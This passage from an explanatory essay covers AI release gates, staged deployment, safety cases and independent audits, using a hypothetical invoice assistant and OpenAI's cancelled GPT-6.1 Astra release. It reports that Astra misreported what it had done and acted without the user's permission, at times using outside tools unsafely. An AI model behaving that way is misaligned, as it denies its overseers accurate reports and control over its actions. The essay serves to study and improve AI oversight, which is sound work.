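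Exceptions add up, even when each is reasonable. Five exceptions that each carry an expected loss of €500 a year come to €2,500, more than the €2,000 the company was prepared to lose. Several may also depend on the same control. If three exceptions all rely on the register being correct, one intruder in the register could leave all three faults open. Someone should therefore review the whole list of exceptions before each release.

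A team may be more tempted to get around the gate by repeating a failed test until the assistant passes. In the test with 60 fraudulent letters, an assistant that writes such letters 10% of the time on average would have about a 14% chance of meeting the 5% limit. With five independent tries, it would have a 53% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.86⁵). The company should allow a new test only after someone has changed the assistant to fix the fault, and the approver should see the results of every run.

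### Several gates instead of one

An advanced model can do harm before release, while it is still in training or only staff are using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI concentrates on keeping the model in closed test environments. Once staff begin to use it, the company tests the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people want, and watches its behaviour closely. It adds protection against misuse by the public when it deploys the model externally.

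OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue certain training runs of their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it hasn't reached yet. A safety case has an advantage over a score in a release decision because its author has to explain why the evidence is enough.

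A strong test result can also make a model harder to release. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety rules. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That level requires stronger safeguards for release.

The invoice company can also release its assistant in stages. The assistant could first prepare payments that nobody sends, while employees pay the same invoices by hand and compare the results. It could then handle payments of up to €500 each to 20 well-known suppliers, and later the rest. A fault that the tests missed would then cost hundreds of euros instead of tens of thousands. But a trial with friendly suppliers is weak evidence about attackers, so it can't replace the attack tests.

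### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff reported in the Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026) that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking the user's permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

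OpenAI therefore didn't let better performance make up for the two faults. In effect, it judged the model by its lowest score instead of its average. The same faults would make the invoice assistant dangerous even if it read every invoice correctly, because it could report a check it never made or change a supplier's record without asking.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful, but the model should also have to meet a fixed minimum score. If a company allowed each new version to score one percentage point lower than the last, scores could fall 12 points in a year of monthly updates without any version failing. A fixed minimum would limit the total decline.

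One cancelled release is also limited evidence of how strict OpenAI's gate is. Zeff describes the cancellation as a rare case among major developers. To judge the gate, an outsider would need to know the pass marks, when OpenAI set them, and which models it has released despite a failure.

### When does an approval lapse?

An approval applies to the system that the testers attacked. The company should therefore record the exact versions of everything it tested and decide in advance which changes require which tests.

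| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Attack tests and honest tasks, plus leak tests if the company has trained the model further |
| New standing instructions | Attack tests and honest tasks |
| New tool, such as access to a calendar | The search for ways that text can get in and data can get out, then attacks aimed at the new tool |
| New input screen or threshold | Detection and false alarms, for each kind of attack |
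| New supplier portal | False alarms on the portal's texts, and attacks written in its format |

Even a short edit to the standing instructions can matter, as the approval policy in OpenAI's workplace tests showed. Repeating every test after each edit would take too long, so the company could run a few hundred attacks automatically every night and the full set before a major change. It should regularly replace some of the nightly attacks, because otherwise the developers will gradually adjust the assistant to those attacks and the results will overstate its resistance.

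If the software won't start with files or settings that differ from the approved versions, nobody has to remember the rule. This check doesn't work for a rented model, because the vendor may change it without notice. For such a model, a clear change in its answers to the saved invoices should suspend the approval until someone has repeated the tests.

### The case for an outside audit

The company tests its own assistant and the vendor tests its own model, so both have a reason to interpret doubtful results generously. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent experts should verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers, much as auditors check a company's accounts. They think publishing more information wouldn't be enough, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret.

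Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the developer gives them. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. So a buyer who hears that a model "passed an audit" should ask at which level.

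In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) make an economic argument for certification. If buyers can't tell a careful developer from one that only makes the same claims, they trust both less, and the careful developer gets no return on its spending. Admitting weaknesses can also hurt an honest firm, since competitors and opposing lawyers can use the admissions against it. A certificate from an independent body would let buyers recognise the careful developer. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, has an interest in certification, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who puts it forward.

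The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer's own staff can stop a release. The stronger argument for outside audit is therefore that outsiders cannot tell when internal review has failed, rather than that it always fails. Outside testers can also find faults in time, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Access, cost and expiry

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. An auditor who holds a copy of a model's weights is one more target for thieves, and notes on how to get past a safeguard would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the developer's premises, under strict confidentiality. That reduces the risk of a leak, but the public must trust conclusions it can't check.

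Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor paid by the developer may lose clients to a more lenient competitor if it fails too many of them. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for waiting periods when people move between auditing and the industry, and for other ways of paying auditors. Audits would still be expensive. If an outside test of the invoice assistant cost €30,000, repeating it after every monthly update would cost €360,000 a year, far more than the company could sensibly spend to prevent its expected losses.

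With monthly updates, a certificate can also be out of date before the buyer reads it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that a test before release covers only a single moment, and that testers usually examine the model instead of the system in which people use it. Brundage and colleagues accept that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a fresh review.

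OpenAI began trying some of these ideas in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The rules cover secure work on site, disputes, conflicts of interest, waiting periods and publication. The arrangement goes further than testing through the public interface, but OpenAI set it up itself. People from three of the four organisations also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which advocates auditing.

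A mid-sized company can get much of the benefit for less money. It could pay outside testers to attack the assistant once before launch, keep their attacks and have its own staff repeat them after each change. The testers would return after a major change, such as a new model, because old attacks gradually become less useful. An audit of the vendor's model could spare the company some tests of the model itself. It wouldn't cover the company's register, permissions or payment software, and the company should ignore it if it covers a different version of the model from the one in the contract.
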